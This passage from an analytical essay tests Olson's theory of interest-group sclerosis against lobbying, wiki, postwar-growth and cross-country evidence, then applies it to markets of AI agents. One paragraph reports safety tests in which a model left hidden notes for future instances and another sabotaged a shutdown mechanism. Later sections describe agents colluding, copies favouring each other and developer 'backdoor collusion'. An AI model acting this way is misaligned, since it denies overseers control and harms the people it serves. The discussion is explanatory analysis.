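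Gray and Lowery found this pattern in the American states. Lowery and Gray (1997), in *How some rules just don't matter*, related the number of organisations registered to lobby each state legislature in 1990 to the size of the state's economy, the square of that size, and how closely the parties competed. Larger economies had more lobbying organisations, but each extra billion dollars of output added fewer of them. Lowery and Gray call the level that these numbers approach the "carrying capacity" of a state's economy. Excluding Florida, where registrations had soared after a dispute over a tax on services, the three variables accounted for about 75% of the variation among states. Lowery and Gray (1993), in *The Density of State Interest Group Systems*, had already found a curved relationship in data from the early 1980s.

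The counts don't seem to be an artefact of registration laws. Moving from a lax law to a strict one lowered the predicted number of organisations in a typical state by only about 26 out of 538, and the effect was not statistically significant.

How crowding affects the number of interest groups is less certain. In their early work, Gray and Lowery found that as states became crowded, new groups kept forming at a constant rate while group deaths rose sharply. In *The expression of density dependence in state communities of organized interests* (2001), they repeated the analysis with more complete data and got "sharply different results", and so put much more weight on how existing lobbies affect the formation of new ones.

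A larger problem with using this work against Olson is that the curve compares large and small states at a single date, whereas his claim is about change over time. The numbers did not level off over time. The average state had 196 registered organisations in 1975 and 587 in 1990, an increase far greater than the economy's growth after inflation. Registrations in all 50 states came to 35,928 in 1997, or about 719 per state. *When Reds are Redder and Blues are Bluer* (Gray, Lowery and colleagues, 2012) used a database with 52,147 lobbying clients in 2007, or about 1,043 per state. The 2007 figure comes from a different source, so part of the increase since 1997 may reflect a change in counting. Even so, any ceiling in 2007 must have been several times higher than the number of lobbies in 1975.

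Gray and Lowery can reply that the ceiling depends on politics as well as the size of the economy. Lobbies have more reason to register when a legislature is considering many bills that affect them, or when a change in the party in power could reverse existing policy. The evidence for this is mixed. Party competition and the ideological distance between the parties had modest effects in the 1997 data, but Gray and colleagues found no clear effect in 2007. Unless someone can predict when the ceiling will rise, it is hard to tell whether there is a ceiling at all.

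Many organisations registered to lobby are not coalitions. In 1990, about 49% of those registered in the states were single institutions, such as a company or a hospital, rather than associations or membership groups. A company that lobbies for itself doesn't have to persuade anyone else to share the cost, so a rise in such registrations is weak evidence that groups are overcoming free riding.

*The Construction of Interest Communities*, by Lowery, Gray and Monogan, shows that comparisons of totals can't easily separate their theory from Olson's. As the number of potential lobbyists grows, Olson's free riding should reduce the share that registers, while their crowding should make the number registered grow more and more slowly. If 10 out of 20 insurers lobby in one state and 14 out of 150 in another, the figures fit both theories. In the 1997 data on health lobbies, the share of health finance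 organisations that lobbied fell from about half in states with fewer than 20 of them to under a tenth in states with more than 150.

Lowery and colleagues still prefer the crowding explanation. Their model fits the data better, though they admit this is "hardly definitive". In seven of the model's eight versions, the number of health lobbies also rose with the number of health bills, which free riding alone gives no reason to expect. A stronger test would be to follow individual groups over time and check whether more of them close when similar groups appear.

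Berkhout, in *Do Institutions Shape the Number of Interest Organizations?*, judges that the theory seems to hold up in the United States and the European Union. In a student thesis on the EU's register of lobbyists, Kuhlenkamp found that the number of corporate groups rises with the annual revenue of the businesses they could represent, but that crowding limits the rise. These studies also mostly compare sectors or places at one time, so they are better evidence for the curve than for a halt to growth in the number of groups.

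### Wikis as they age

Online communities offer a closer view of what happens inside an organisation over time, because their software records every action. Wikis, which are websites that their readers can edit, are especially useful because thousands of them run on identical software and began at different dates.

The German sociologist Robert Michels proposed an "iron law of oligarchy" in the early twentieth century. He thought that as democratic organisations grow, a small group of early members comes to monopolise power and uses it for its own ends. Shaw and Hill, in *Laboratories of Oligarchy?* (2014), tested this on wikis hosted by the company Wikia. They started with 76,473 wikis, took the 1% with the most contributors, and removed those with faulty data, which left 683. Their data on these wikis covered 2004 to April 2010 and contained 146,858 weekly observations.

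Administrators on these wikis can delete pages and block users. Adding an administrator takes no extra resources, and the software sets no limit on their number. Yet when the number of contributors grew by a factor of about 2.7, the odds of a wiki adding an administrator in a given week fell by 19%, after allowing for its age, its activity and the number of administrators it already had. On one wiki about Seattle, contributors kept arriving until 2010, but nobody had become an administrator since late 2005.

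Shaw and Hill also found that as wikis grew, administrators made more of the edits to the pages where a community sets its policies, and more often undid the work of experienced contributors. The count of reversals excludes newcomers' edits so that it reflects disagreements more than spam removal. Both effects are small. When the number of contributors doubles, administrators' policy edits rise by roughly 2% and their reversals of experienced editors by roughly 3%, given the same overall activity. Michels would have expected both increases, but Shaw and Hill doubt that members would notice changes this small.

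Konieczny's *Governance, Organization, and Democracy on the Internet* (2009) reaches a more hopeful conclusion. It traces how Wikipedia's policy on verifying facts evolved, and finds many factors that prevent or slow oligarchy there. Both studies can be right, since Wikipedia may be unusually open compared with the average across hundreds of wikis.

Wikis also tend to stop growing. The number of active contributors to the English Wikipedia rose exponentially until March 2007 and then began to fall. Halfaker and colleagues argued in 2013 that the community had caused the decline by rejecting more newcomers' edits and making its rules harder to change. TeBlunthuis, Shaw and Hill repeated most of that analysis on more than 700 large Wikia wikis in *Revisiting “The Rise and Decline” in a Population of Peer Production Projects* (2018). The average wiki followed the same course. As it aged, newcomers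 became less likely to stay, particularly if somebody had undone their first edits. Changes to the pages that set a wiki's norms also became less likely to survive, and those made by long-standing editors survived more often than those made by newer ones.

The wikis started at different times, so TeBlunthuis and colleagues could rule out some outside causes. If Facebook or smartphones had drawn contributors away, all the wikis should have declined in the same years, but they declined at similar ages. University of Washington (2025) describes later work by Hill's team on a wider range of sites, where new content rises steeply, then gradually declines after five to seven years.

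These studies don't count coalitions, and an administrator who blocks an edit collects no rent. The decline may also have an innocent cause, such as a mature encyclopedia having fewer easy articles left to write. *Revisiting the ‘Rise and Decline’* (Community Data Science Collective, 2018) reports that nobody has explained the pattern satisfactorily. The wikis do show that rules can harden within a few years while the group in charge stays small. Olson's theory requires the number of groups to keep rising, but the wikis' rules could harden without that.

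### What a ceiling would change

If the number of groups levels off, a society's age should eventually stop mattering. With b = 4 and d = 0.05, a society has 74 groups after 50 years and 80 after 200, so the older society should be only slightly more rigid. Britain's long history would have left it worse off than West Germany in 1950, but the difference would have almost disappeared by 2000. This contradicts Olson's picture of an ever-deepening decline.

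Interest groups could still do harm after their number stopped growing. If each of 80 groups destroyed 0.1% of national income a year, together they would cost about 8% of it every year while their number stayed at 80. If they also delayed new technology, growth would be permanently slower, but it would not keep slowing. Finding out whether real groups do this much damage requires evidence on growth rather than counts of groups.

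The groups could also become more entrenched while their number stayed the same. In the model, every group has the same chance of dissolving, so only about six of the 80 would be more than 50 years old. But Unger and Van Waarden note that associations are most likely to fail when they are new. Once a group has survived its first years, it may last much longer than average, and old groups would then make up a growing share of the total.

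A group's gains may also outlast the group. If each of the four groups that form every year gets one rule passed, and nobody ever repeals a rule, then after a century the society has 80 groups and 400 rules, most of them won by groups that no longer exist. On the shared computer, the four agents that reserved the morning hours might fall out or forget their agreement within a month, and the scheduler would keep blocking the other eight from those hours.

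## Do interest groups slow economic growth?

Olson's fifth premise is that coalitions slow an economy's response to change, for example by delaying the use of a new machine or keeping workers in a declining industry. Most researchers have tested this indirectly, by checking whether places with older or more numerous interest groups grow more slowly. Their results bear on two of his nine implications, the fourth (that coalitions lower efficiency and income) and the seventh (that they reduce growth by slowing the adoption of new technology and the movement of resources).

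### West Germany, Japan and Britain

Olson's leading example was the aftermath of the Second World War. He argued that dictatorship, defeat and occupation had destroyed the old coalitions in Germany and Japan, while Britain's survived. In the 1950s, West Germany's output grew by about 8% a year and Britain's by less than 3%.

Eichengreen and Ritschl (2008), in *Understanding West German Economic Growth in the 1950s*, looked for the source of this gap by calculating the growth of total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. They took the growth in output per unit of labour and subtracted a third of the growth in capital per unit of labour. For West Germany in the 1950s this gives 6.94% − 4.64%/3, or about 5.4% a year, compared with 1.2% in Britain. Most of West Germany's lead therefore came from using its workers and machines better. Olson's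 theory predicts this for a country that has got rid of its cartels and restrictive work rules, but recovery from wartime chaos would have the same effect.

| | West Germany | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Change in productivity, 1944–46 | −69% | −12% |
| Productivity in 1950, as a share of its 1944 level | 68% | 95% |
| Productivity growth per year, 1950–60 | 5.39% | 1.19% |
| Productivity growth per year, 1960–73 | 1.82% | 1.85% |

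Ruined factories explain little of the collapse in the first row. From mid-1944, Allied bombers concentrated on power supplies, synthetic fuel plants and railways. In 1948 West German industry still had 13% more capacity than in 1936, but for years it couldn't get enough coal to use that capacity fully. Once supplies resumed, output could rise quickly whether or not any coalition had disappeared.

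By a rough calculation, recovery could explain two thirds of West Germany's productivity growth in the 1950s. In 1950, productivity was still at least 30% below its 1941 level, and returning to that level over ten years would take growth of about 3.6% a year.

Olson's account also doesn't easily explain the end of the boom. Between 1960 and 1973, productivity grew equally fast in West Germany and Britain. Any coalitions West Germany had formed since the war were less than 30 years old, while some of Britain's were over a century old, so West Germany should still have grown faster. Olson could reply that West Germany's coalitions had already grown back, but that would mean they took only about 15 years to accumulate, and he had described a process lasting generations.

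Elsewhere in Western Europe, countries whose output had fallen furthest around the war tended to grow fastest afterwards. Eichengreen and Ritschl estimated this relationship for 15 countries, controlling for each country's initial income and share of workers in farming. When they measured the wartime loss from 1938 to 1948, West Germany still grew about 1.1 percentage points a year faster than their equation predicted. When they measured it from 1941 to 1946, which captures the collapse better, the unexplained growth fell to about 0.6 points, and it fell below 0.3 when they calculated growth rates more exactly. Neither of the last two figures was statistically different from zero, although with only 15 countries a real effect of half a point could easily go undetected.

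Other economists give recovery a smaller role. *Reassessing the Wirtschaftswunder* (Dumke, 1990) studied 16 rich countries from 1950 to 1980 and found that reconstruction and catching up with more advanced technology both contributed substantially to growth. *West German Growth and Institutions 1945-90* (Carlin) found that investment, labour and catch-up could explain West Germany's growth from 1960 to 1973, but could not fully explain its growth in the 1950s. Japan also had industries to restart and foreign technology to copy, so its fast growth is equally ambiguous.

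The war disrupted supplies and organisations at the same time, which makes their effects hard to separate. An experimenter could dissolve the agents' coalitions on the shared computer while leaving the machine running.

### Did West Germany's coalitions survive?

Eichengreen and Ritschl found that many of West Germany's coalitions survived the war, which weakens the argument that their destruction explains the country's growth. The occupation authorities revived the trade unions of the 1920s, with many of the same leaders, and encouraged them to bargain for whole industries again. They also split the large banks into regional ones, but the successors of Deutsche Bank kept a shadow board that coordinated their strategies and shared out revenues. The regional banks merged after West Germany regained its sovereignty in 1955.

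Heavy industry delayed a law against cartels until 1957. The law exempted the areas that Germany had regulated after the Great Depression and largely copied their rules from the 1930s. Restrictions on pharmacies and the midwives' monopoly survived into the twenty-first century. One lasting change was the division of IG Farben, a giant chemical company, into four firms.

Britain was not obviously worse. Agreements to limit competition covered about 60% of its manufacturing in the 1930s and during the war, and it made no serious effort to discourage them until 1956. If both countries had cartels, powerful unions and weak competition laws, these things can't easily explain why one grew almost three times as fast as the other.

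Paqué (1994), in *The Causes of Post-War Slumps and Miracles*, compared Germany after each of the two world wars and also rejected Olson's explanation. After 1945, all the major interest groups quickly regained their traditional strength and were not much more encompassing than before. Paqué suggests that Germany's stable system of organised bargaining made the economy slow to adjust to shocks, so bad shocks did more harm and good shocks brought more growth. For example, if wages respond slowly to changes in productivity, an unexpected fall in productivity leads to job losses, while an unexpected rise leaves firms with more profit to invest.

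On this view, organised groups slow adjustment, as the fifth premise requires, but slow adjustment doesn't always slow growth. An economy can benefit from rigid wages while productivity is rising faster than anyone expected.

The strongest remaining defence of Olson is that organisations may survive and still lose power. Carlin emphasises West Germany's openness to foreign trade and the end of officials' traditional support for cartels. German courts had enforced cartel agreements since 1897, so even a law full of exceptions made a difference. Foreign competition could also have limited what a surviving cartel could charge. But if this defence is right, open markets and changed rules weakened the organisations, and the destruction of organisations mattered much less than Olson thought.

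Eichengreen and Ritschl go further and argue that stable institutions helped West Germany recover. Their evidence for this is weaker because they show that the institutions survived and that the economy grew quickly, but not that it would have grown more slowly without them. In 1950, for instance, the miners' union won pay rises of 9% and 10% while low investment in coal and related industries left the country short of energy.

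Some of the clearest evidence of harm comes from Britain. Eichengreen and Ritschl cite research by Charles Bean and Nicholas Crafts on 137 British industries. Productivity growth was up to one percentage point a year lower in workplaces with several unions than in those with one. Each union defended its own members' rights on the shop floor, which made work rules hard to change. Unions and employers also agreed that a post-war body set up to import American production methods should not investigate restrictive practices.

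This bears on the fifth premise much more directly than a comparison of national growth rates does, because it concerns a specific obstacle to new methods. It also fits Olson's view that one encompassing group does less damage than several narrow ones. But older industries may have had both more unions and fewer opportunities to improve. Comparing one union with several also doesn't show what would have happened with none.

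### Older and younger American states

The American states share a currency and an open internal market, so comparing them avoids some of the problems of comparing countries. Olson and the economist Kwang Choi found that total income and income per person grew more slowly in older states, as McLaughlin and Wong (2024) recount in *The Causal Effect of Regulations on Economic Growth*. This was true both from 1946 to 1978 and from 1965 to 1978. States where more workers belonged to unions also grew more slowly.

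Later researchers got similar results with other measures. McLaughlin and Wong cite one study that found income per person grew more slowly where business associations' revenue made up a larger share of state income. They omitted a 1988 study by Gray and Lowery, which did not support Olson, from their summary because they objected to how it measured interest-group power.

Wallis and Oates (1988), in *Does Economic Sclerosis Set in with Age?*, tested the state-age result on data covering the twentieth century and found no convincing evidence for it. They also found that younger states typically had relatively large governments, although Olson's theory seems to predict smaller ones.

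Wallis and Oates's main difficulty was migration. Suppose income per person grows by 2% a year everywhere, but the population grows by 0.5% a year in an old state and by 2% in a young one. Total income will then grow by about 2.5% a year in the old state and 4% in the young one. This gap is a symptom of sclerosis if people are leaving the old state because its coalitions have kept out new employers, but not if they are leaving for cheap land or warm winters. Wallis and Oates found support for Olson's theory only when they attributed all migration to the causes he proposed, which is surely too generous.

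McLaughlin and Wong used state age for a different purpose, to estimate how regulation affects growth. They counted how often five restrictive expressions, such as "shall" and "may not", appear in each state's laws and regulations. The average state had about 276,000 of these restrictions, and the highest count was nine times the lowest. In a simple comparison, states with more restrictions did not grow significantly more slowly. But that comparison could hide a real effect if, for instance, slow-growing states respond by cutting their rules.

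They therefore first predicted each state's number of restrictions from its age, allowing for its population and area when it joined the Union. A state 100 years older than another had about 46% more restrictions. Then they compared growth with the predicted number instead of the actual one, because current economic troubles can't change a state's age. They estimated that 10% more restrictions reduce a state's growth by 0.37 percentage points a year, at a time when the average state grew by 2.4%. In the Pacific Legal Foundation's *The Impact of State-Level Regulatory Accumulation on Economic Growth* (2026), McLaughlin later used this figure to argue for cutting regulation.

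The two-step method works only if a state's age affects its growth solely through regulation. But under Olson's theory, older states should also have more private cartels and restrictive unions, and the method would attribute all the harm these do to regulation. It would also attribute to regulation the effect of any migration to younger states that happened for other reasons, since McLaughlin and Wong measured growth in total output.

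By their estimates, a state 100 years older than another should grow about 1.4 percentage points a year more slowly. If that gap lasted 50 years, the older state's output would halve relative to the younger one's. A divergence that large is more plausible for total output than for income per person, because millions of Americans have moved to younger states.

McLaughlin and Wong checked whether region could explain their result by using longitude in place of age. The estimated harm was slightly larger than before but not statistically significant, and they concluded that region was not responsible. However, the estimate is too imprecise to rule region out, and its size gives some reason to suspect that region played a part.

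The data are also few, with 77 observations from 48 states, each covering a single year's growth. Age predicts the number of restrictions rather weakly, which can make this method unreliable. A test designed for that problem still pointed to some harm, but the range was wide, from about 0.1 to 1.2 points of lost growth for 10% more restrictions.

By contrast, Ash, Morelli and Vannoni (2025) found in *More Laws, More Growth?* that more detailed state laws increased economic growth between 1965 and 2012. They suggest that detail reduces legal uncertainty, which makes firms more willing to invest in particular business relationships. For example, a supplier is more likely to build a machine that only one customer can use if the law is clear about what happens when that customer cancels.

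Both results could be right, since the studies cover different periods and count different things. Ash and colleagues caution in VoxEU's *Regulation and economic growth* that their finding is probably specific to places like the American states, where legislators can learn from each other and government agencies are fairly capable. The disagreement also shows that the amount of law is a poor measure of the coalitions in Olson's theory, because laws can protect outsiders from a coalition as well as protect its privileges.

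A count of rules also does not distinguish rules that a lobby still defends from rules whose sponsors have disappeared. Both kinds may reduce output, but the second should be much easier to repeal.

### Interest groups in rich and poor countries

Tests that count interest groups directly are closer to Olson's theory. *Interest Groups and Investment* (Coates and Heckelman, 2003) used counts from 42 countries to test whether groups affect the share of national income invested in physical capital, such as buildings and machines. In OECD countries, more groups went with less investment. In developing countries, groups had no effect or were slightly beneficial.

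Olson's arithmetic doesn't obviously explain this difference, because a narrow coalition should tolerate as much damage in a poor country as in a rich one. Perhaps associations in poorer countries more often provide services that the government doesn't, such as a way to settle commercial disputes.

*Special-Interest Groups and Growth* (Wilson, Coates and Heckelman 2007), a larger study, used 169 observations from 86 countries at two points in time. Countries with more interest groups tended to have slower growth in output, the capital stock and productivity. The productivity result matters most here, because blocked technology and misplaced resources should reduce how much an economy produces with the same workers and machines. The OECD then had only 30 members, so most of these countries must have been outside it, and the harm may not be confined to rich countries after all.

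The economists published a version of this study in 2011. According to the abstract reprinted by Lewis (2011) in *Costs and Benefits*, they again found that countries with more groups grew more slowly, accumulated less capital and had lower productivity growth. They hoped that counting groups across both countries and time would make it easier than in earlier work to separate cause from effect. This is the best cross-country evidence for Olson, though two dates per country give only limited evidence of whether the groups or the slow growth came first.

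Researchers who measured membership instead of the number of groups got different results. Knack (2003), in *Groups, Growth and Trust*, compared Olson's theory with the political scientist Robert Putnam's view that belonging to associations builds trust and so helps an economy. Knack found little support for Olson and only mixed support for Putnam. *Does social capital have an economic payoff?* (1997) reports that group membership in 29 market economies was not associated with better economic performance. Beugelsdijk and van Schaik (2003), in *Social Capital and Regional Economic Growth*, found that European regions with more associational activity grew faster between 1950 and 1998.

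These membership studies are weaker evidence against Olson than they first appear. Many people join associations to sing or play football and have no interest in changing tariffs. The most damaging coalition might be a cartel of six firms, which would barely affect a membership survey.

### Proxies and reverse causation

A count of groups is also only a proxy. Olson's theory depends on how much each coalition takes, how much damage it does, and how much of that damage its own members bear, which researchers can't measure. A simple count gives a beekeepers' society the same weight as a steel cartel, and it falls when groups merge, as Sweden's unions did.

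Unger and Van Waarden point out that Olson never explicitly wrote that more groups are worse. That conclusion follows from his claim that stable societies decline as groups multiply. But he also thought that much of the harm arose because some interests were better organised than others, so the effect of another group depends on which group it is. A new consumers' association, for example, might reduce the damage by opposing a cartel.

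Tests that relate a society's age directly to its growth leave interest groups "implicitly in the background", as Heckelman observes. Older societies differ from younger ones in many ways, such as how much unused land they have and how old their industries are, and any of these differences could explain slower growth.

In Olson's theory, the best conditions for growth should come just after an upheaval, if people expect stability to last. Upheaval may destroy coalitions, but constant upheaval creates new opportunities to seek rents, so Olson didn't expect growth to rise steadily with instability. A study that groups post-war West Germany with a country that has a coup every five years could therefore miss a real effect of coalitions.

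The direction of causation is also uncertain. Steelmakers who are losing customers have a strong reason to lobby for protection, so slow growth can create interest groups. In that case, a country with many groups and a stagnant economy would appear to confirm Olson's theory even if the groups had done little harm.

Differences in income can make countries with more interest groups grow more slowly, even if neither the groups nor the slow growth causes the other. Bischoff argues that the number of groups may rise simply because an economy is developing. Poorer countries can sometimes grow faster by copying technology that richer ones already use. Suppose a rich country has 1,000 groups and grows by 2% a year, while a poorer one has 200 groups and grows by 5%. The rich country has less technology left to copy, which could explain the whole difference in growth, so a fair test has to compare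 countries at similar levels of income.

The bias can also be in the opposite direction. A growing economy creates new industries, which then form associations. Ash and colleagues noted in a 2022 draft that a larger economy may also need more laws because it has more industries to regulate. If growth produces groups and laws faster than they reduce growth, a simple comparison could make harmful coalitions look harmless or even useful.

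### Fifty works and a meta-analysis

In 2007, Heckelman reviewed more than 50 works on institutional sclerosis, including statistical tests and detailed histories of individual countries. He concluded that they generally, but not universally, support Olson's theory. McLaughlin and Wong report that, of the 28 statistical studies he counted, 16 (57%) supported the theory, five (18%) gave mixed results and seven (25%) gave no support.

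Heckelman found no systematic difference in support between statistical and historical work, between types of publication, or between American and European authors. This makes it less likely that one academic community was just confirming its own beliefs, but we can't tell from these comparisons how many unsuccessful tests went unpublished.

The 16 favourable studies also aren't fully independent of one another, because many used Olson's own approach, often with data from the same American states or rich countries. If migration or catch-up growth biased the results of one study, it probably biased several. McLaughlin and Wong, who accept Olson's theory, caution that all the statistical studies in the review show only correlations.

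Hager (2020), in *Special Interest Groups and Growth*, combined the conflicting results in a meta-regression, a statistical analysis of earlier statistical analyses that can show whether studies get different answers because they use, say, different countries or measures. She compared whole studies by their characteristics, then used individual regression results to estimate what made a result more or less likely to support Olson. She concluded that Olson's theory is probably too complex for such methods to test on their own, and that a proper test should also examine the institutions through which groups act.

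Heckelman and Hager agree that the findings conflict, but Heckelman sees general support for Olson's theory because most results favour it, while Hager doubts that such tests can settle the question. Hager's caution seems more justified, because combining studies doesn't remove a weakness they share. But if regressions are too crude for a null result to count against Olson's theory, a positive result can't confirm it either.

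Cole (2014), in *Short- and long-term growth effects of special interest groups*, also called the earlier results mixed and inconclusive, and suggested that many researchers had overlooked the difference between short-term and long-term effects. A subsidy may raise investment in one industry for a few years but keep workers there long after they would have been more productive elsewhere. A study covering only those first years would count the subsidy as a success. Rules that block new technology may do no measurable harm until one appears.

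## Why AI agents might organise, and why they might not

Researchers studying human societies can assume that people have interests of their own and find it hard to organise. Neither assumption is certain to hold for AI agents, which may have no interests of their own to defend, or may organise so easily that Olson's argument fails, because it depends on some groups being unable to organise.

### Agents' interests and their principals' interests

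One objection to applying Olson's theory to AI agents is that agents only serve their principals. A steelworker who joins a union wants higher pay, but an agent doesn't keep the credits it wins. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Coasean Singularity?* that agents get no utility from being paid. Agents also have no salaries to protect, unlike the officers who Olson says help keep old organisations alive. Hadfield and Koh add that most people dislike work, whereas designers can in principle give agents objectives that leave them no reason to shirk.

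But agents with no interests of their own can still form a coalition on behalf of those they represent. The twelve companies on the shared computer all want early hours, so an agent told to finish its company's work quickly has a reason to join a bloc that reserves the mornings. A bloc of four such agents would be a coalition of their four companies, even if none of the companies knew it existed.

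Common ownership removes this reason only if the agents pursue the owner's overall interest. Hadfield and Koh note that developers typically train agents for narrow goals, such as serving as many customers as possible. Agents from two departments of the same company, each judged by how many customers it serves, could compete for the same customers even though the company gains nothing.

Agents may even defend their principals' interests more stubbornly than the principals would. A negotiator who is less eager to settle than you are can often get you a better deal, and an owner can choose an agent's preferences much more freely than a human negotiator's. Suppose two companies are dividing 100 credits' worth of machine time, and each tells its agent to accept no less than 60. Either instruction would work against a flexible opponent, but together the agents demand 120, so they reach no deal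 and the time goes unused. Hadfield and Koh warn of this kind of "race to the bottom".

Agents might also form attachments that no principal asked for. Tomašev and colleagues cite research by Köster and colleagues on agents that spontaneously learn to favour members of their own group over outsiders. Caution could cause this. An agent that has found two reliable partners for swapping hours may keep dealing with them because strangers have sometimes let it down, so its owner misses out when a stranger offers a better hour.

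Some evidence suggests that agents act to preserve themselves. Hadfield and Koh report that in safety tests, Anthropic's model Claude tried to leave hidden notes for future instances of itself when it expected to lose its memory, and OpenAI's o3 sabotaged a mechanism for shutting it down. This weakly supports Olson's first premise, that participants have separate and lasting interests. But an agent protecting its own memory does not yet share an interest in a rule with other agents. Hadfield and Koh also cite researchers who question whether language models have stable preferences, and an interest that changes with the wording of a prompt won't last long enough to make a rule worth defending. The premise is much more likely to hold where the agents have rival owners.

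### Rents in an agent economy

Tomašev and colleagues list computing power, private datasets, high-priority slots and specialised tools among the things agents could bid for. A scarce resource gives its holder a rent only if something stops competitors from bidding the gain away.

An early place in a queue gives its holder a rent if it costs less than others would pay for it. The four agents on the shared computer can resell their morning hours at a profit only because their rule excludes the other eight. In an open auction, they would have to pay about the resale price, and the rent would go to the machine's operator.

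A high search ranking brings a seller more customers. If the ranking follows quality, the extra income rewards and encourages better work. The income is a rent if the seller holds its place for some other reason, such as belonging to the company that runs the search. Shahidi and colleagues warn that agents supplied by a platform may steer users towards what suits the platform. They also note that firms have begun tailoring content to influence language models. But an agent that compares every offer has no reason to prefer the one at the top, so rankings may become less valuable.

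Reputation scores let established agents charge more. Suppose an agent with 500 good reviews charges 12 credits for a job that a newcomer would do equally well for 10. Some of the difference may pay for a lower risk of failure. The rest is rent, and lasts as long as newcomers can't get the first jobs that would earn them reviews. Hadfield and Koh suggest that erasing some records might stop customers from crowding onto a few agents with long, favourable histories.

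The right to verify other agents' work earns a rent if only a few agents hold it. If checking a program costs 1 credit and three approved checkers charge 5, they earn 4 credits per check that open competition would remove. Hadfield and Koh think agents working in law or finance may need something like an occupational licence. Such licences can protect customers who can't judge quality. But den Hertog explained in *General Theories of Regulation* (1998) that established producers also benefit when newcomers have to meet higher standards than they do.

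A vote on the rules produces no income directly, but others may pay for it because it can create or protect any of these rents. That payment is itself a rent because the law or the software limits who can vote. One vote per agent is a risky limit because copying software costs almost nothing. If one of the twelve companies registered twelve more agents, it would have 13 votes against the other companies' 11. Shahidi and colleagues expect attacks that use fake identities to become harder to detect as agents become more common.

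Agents will also destroy some existing rents. Many people choose phone contracts that don't suit their usage, and phone companies profit from these mistakes. Shahidi and colleagues expect agents to choose better, which would leave less rent to capture in such markets.

### Cheaper ways to organise

Transaction costs are the costs of using a market, such as learning prices, negotiating terms, writing contracts and checking that others keep them. The British economist Ronald Coase argued in 1937 that these costs help explain why firms exist. Shahidi and colleagues think agents could do much of this work at very low cost. But cartel members also have to find each other, agree on shares and check for cheating, so the same savings would make cartels cheaper to run.

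Cheap communication doesn't end free riding by itself. The 500 firms seeking a tax break could message each other for free, and each would still prefer the others to pay for the campaign. Free riding would end if the whole campaign cost less than one firm stood to gain from it. If agents did all the research and writing for $15, any firm would pay the full cost, because its own share of the tax break is $20.

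Free riding could return in larger campaigns because they need more computing. An agent may be willing to write arguments for hours, but its owner pays for the computing and would rather another member's agent did the work.

Copies of one model can organise more easily because they can predict each other. If one copy decides that contributing is sensible, others with the same information will probably decide the same. This works less well when their owners give them different instructions, since a copy told to minimise costs may free ride on the rest.

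Agents can also bargain faster and with many partners at once. Shahidi and colleagues note that computing power limits agents more than time does, so they can start negotiating early and continue for longer. But they may not reach agreement sooner. People often give in because they have other things to do, whereas an agent that loses almost nothing by waiting can hold out for a better share.

Easier coordination could even make coalitions unnecessary. Hadfield and Koh describe a model in which falling organisational costs cause a sudden shift from many specialised firms to a few large ones that operate across many industries. If the four companies with the morning hours merged, they would have no free riding to overcome. The merged company could still defend the morning rule, but a count of coalitions would no longer include it.

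### A deal between two programs

Some agents may be able to read each other's code before they act, which lets them make commitments that people can't. Suppose A and B, two members of the morning bloc, each decide once whether to help defend their rule. Helping costs the helper 3 credits and gives A and B 2 credits each.

| | B helps | B doesn't help |
|---|---|---|
| A helps | Each gains 1 | A loses 1, B gains 2 |
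| A doesn't help | A gains 2, B loses 1 | Neither gains |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Whatever B does, A is 1 credit better off not helping, and the same is true for B. So neither helps, although both would be better off if both helped.

Now suppose each member submits a program that decides for it, and each program can read the other. A's program helps if B's program is identical to it, and otherwise doesn't. If B submits the same program, both help and each gains 1. If B submits anything else, A's program doesn't help, so B gets 0 at best. Once both have submitted this program, neither has a reason to change it.

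Hadfield and Koh credit this idea, called program equilibrium, to a 2004 paper by the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz. It makes cooperation possible in a single encounter, without reputation or the threat of later punishment. But it doesn't guarantee cooperation, because two programs that never help are also in equilibrium. The rule is also fragile, since one extra space in B's program would make the two programs differ. More recent work studies agents that predict what the other will do instead of requiring identical code.

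The same method could work for the 500 firms. Each could submit a program that pays $2 only if all the others submit it too. A firm that refused would save $2 and lose its $20 share, so the group wouldn't need a selective incentive. But one faulty program could stop the campaign, and any firm could demand a larger share for taking part. If the programs required only 490 firms, the deal would survive up to ten refusals, but every firm would rather be one of the ten that pay nothing.

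Today's agents are hard to read in this way because their models have hundreds of billions of parameters that nobody fully understands, and owners usually hide the instructions they add. A small separate program that holds each member's deposit would be more practical, because the members could check it even if they couldn't check each other. But if the operator could read the program too, it might detect the deal and ban it.

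### Which of Olson's implications weaken

Olson claimed that interests organise unequally and that small groups have an advantage. These two claims weaken most for AI agents, because both depend on large groups finding it hard to organise. His claim that coalitions decide slowly weakens if agents can renegotiate a price in minutes, but it would still hold if their owners had to approve every change.

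Faster bargaining also removes one of his two reasons for expecting coalitions to delay new technology. The other reason, that some members would lose from the change, still applies. The four agents could agree within seconds to oppose a faster machine that would make their morning hours less valuable.

Making it easier for agents to organise does not limit the damage that a narrow coalition will accept, or give the morning bloc a reason to admit a fifth member. Coalitions would form faster, and so accumulate faster unless they also broke up more easily.

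### A thousand copies with rival owners

Suppose a market has 2,000 agents, and 1,000 of them are copies of one model. Each copy has a different owner, and the owners compete. When a copy needs a job done, it hires another copy for 104 credits even though an agent that isn't a copy offers to do the same job for 100. The copies have never discussed this or promised each other anything.

The outsiders lose customers, but not all owners of the copies gain. If an owner's agent buys as many jobs as it sells, the owner pays 4 credits more on each purchase and earns 4 more on each sale. The higher price therefore leaves that owner no better off. Owners whose agents mostly sell gain at the expense of those whose agents mostly buy.

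The copies would show both signs that Kumar and colleagues look for in the shared-computer experiment, since they treat equal offers unequally and pass up better deals. But they share a bias that has some of the effects of a coalition, and they aren't a distributional coalition in Olson's sense, because nobody has organised them. No copy would punish another for buying from an outsider, and none would necessarily object if the market's operator banned copies from favouring each other.

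Such a bias could spread further than a coalition. It needs no selective incentives, so a million copies could maintain it as easily as a thousand. The copies make up half of this market, but they wouldn't hold back as an encompassing coalition might, because nobody is adding up their owners' losses. However, a bias can't recruit allies or change tactics, and the developer might be able to remove it with one update.

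The bias would produce a coalition if somebody organised to defend it. Owners who mostly sell might notice the extra income and jointly oppose a rule requiring equal treatment. The developer could also profit from the bias. Hadfield and Koh raise the possibility of "backdoor collusion", in which a company sells agents that keep prices above the competitive level. The owners would get the benefits of a cartel without meeting, and the developer, as a single firm, would have no free riding to overcome.

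### Becker's case for competition among groups

If organising became easy for everyone, the victims of a coalition could organise too. The four agents keep only 40 credits a day from the morning rule after paying to defend it. The other eight could offer them 50 a day to drop it, which would leave both sides better off. Olson thought his argument was probably wrong if every group could bargain like this.

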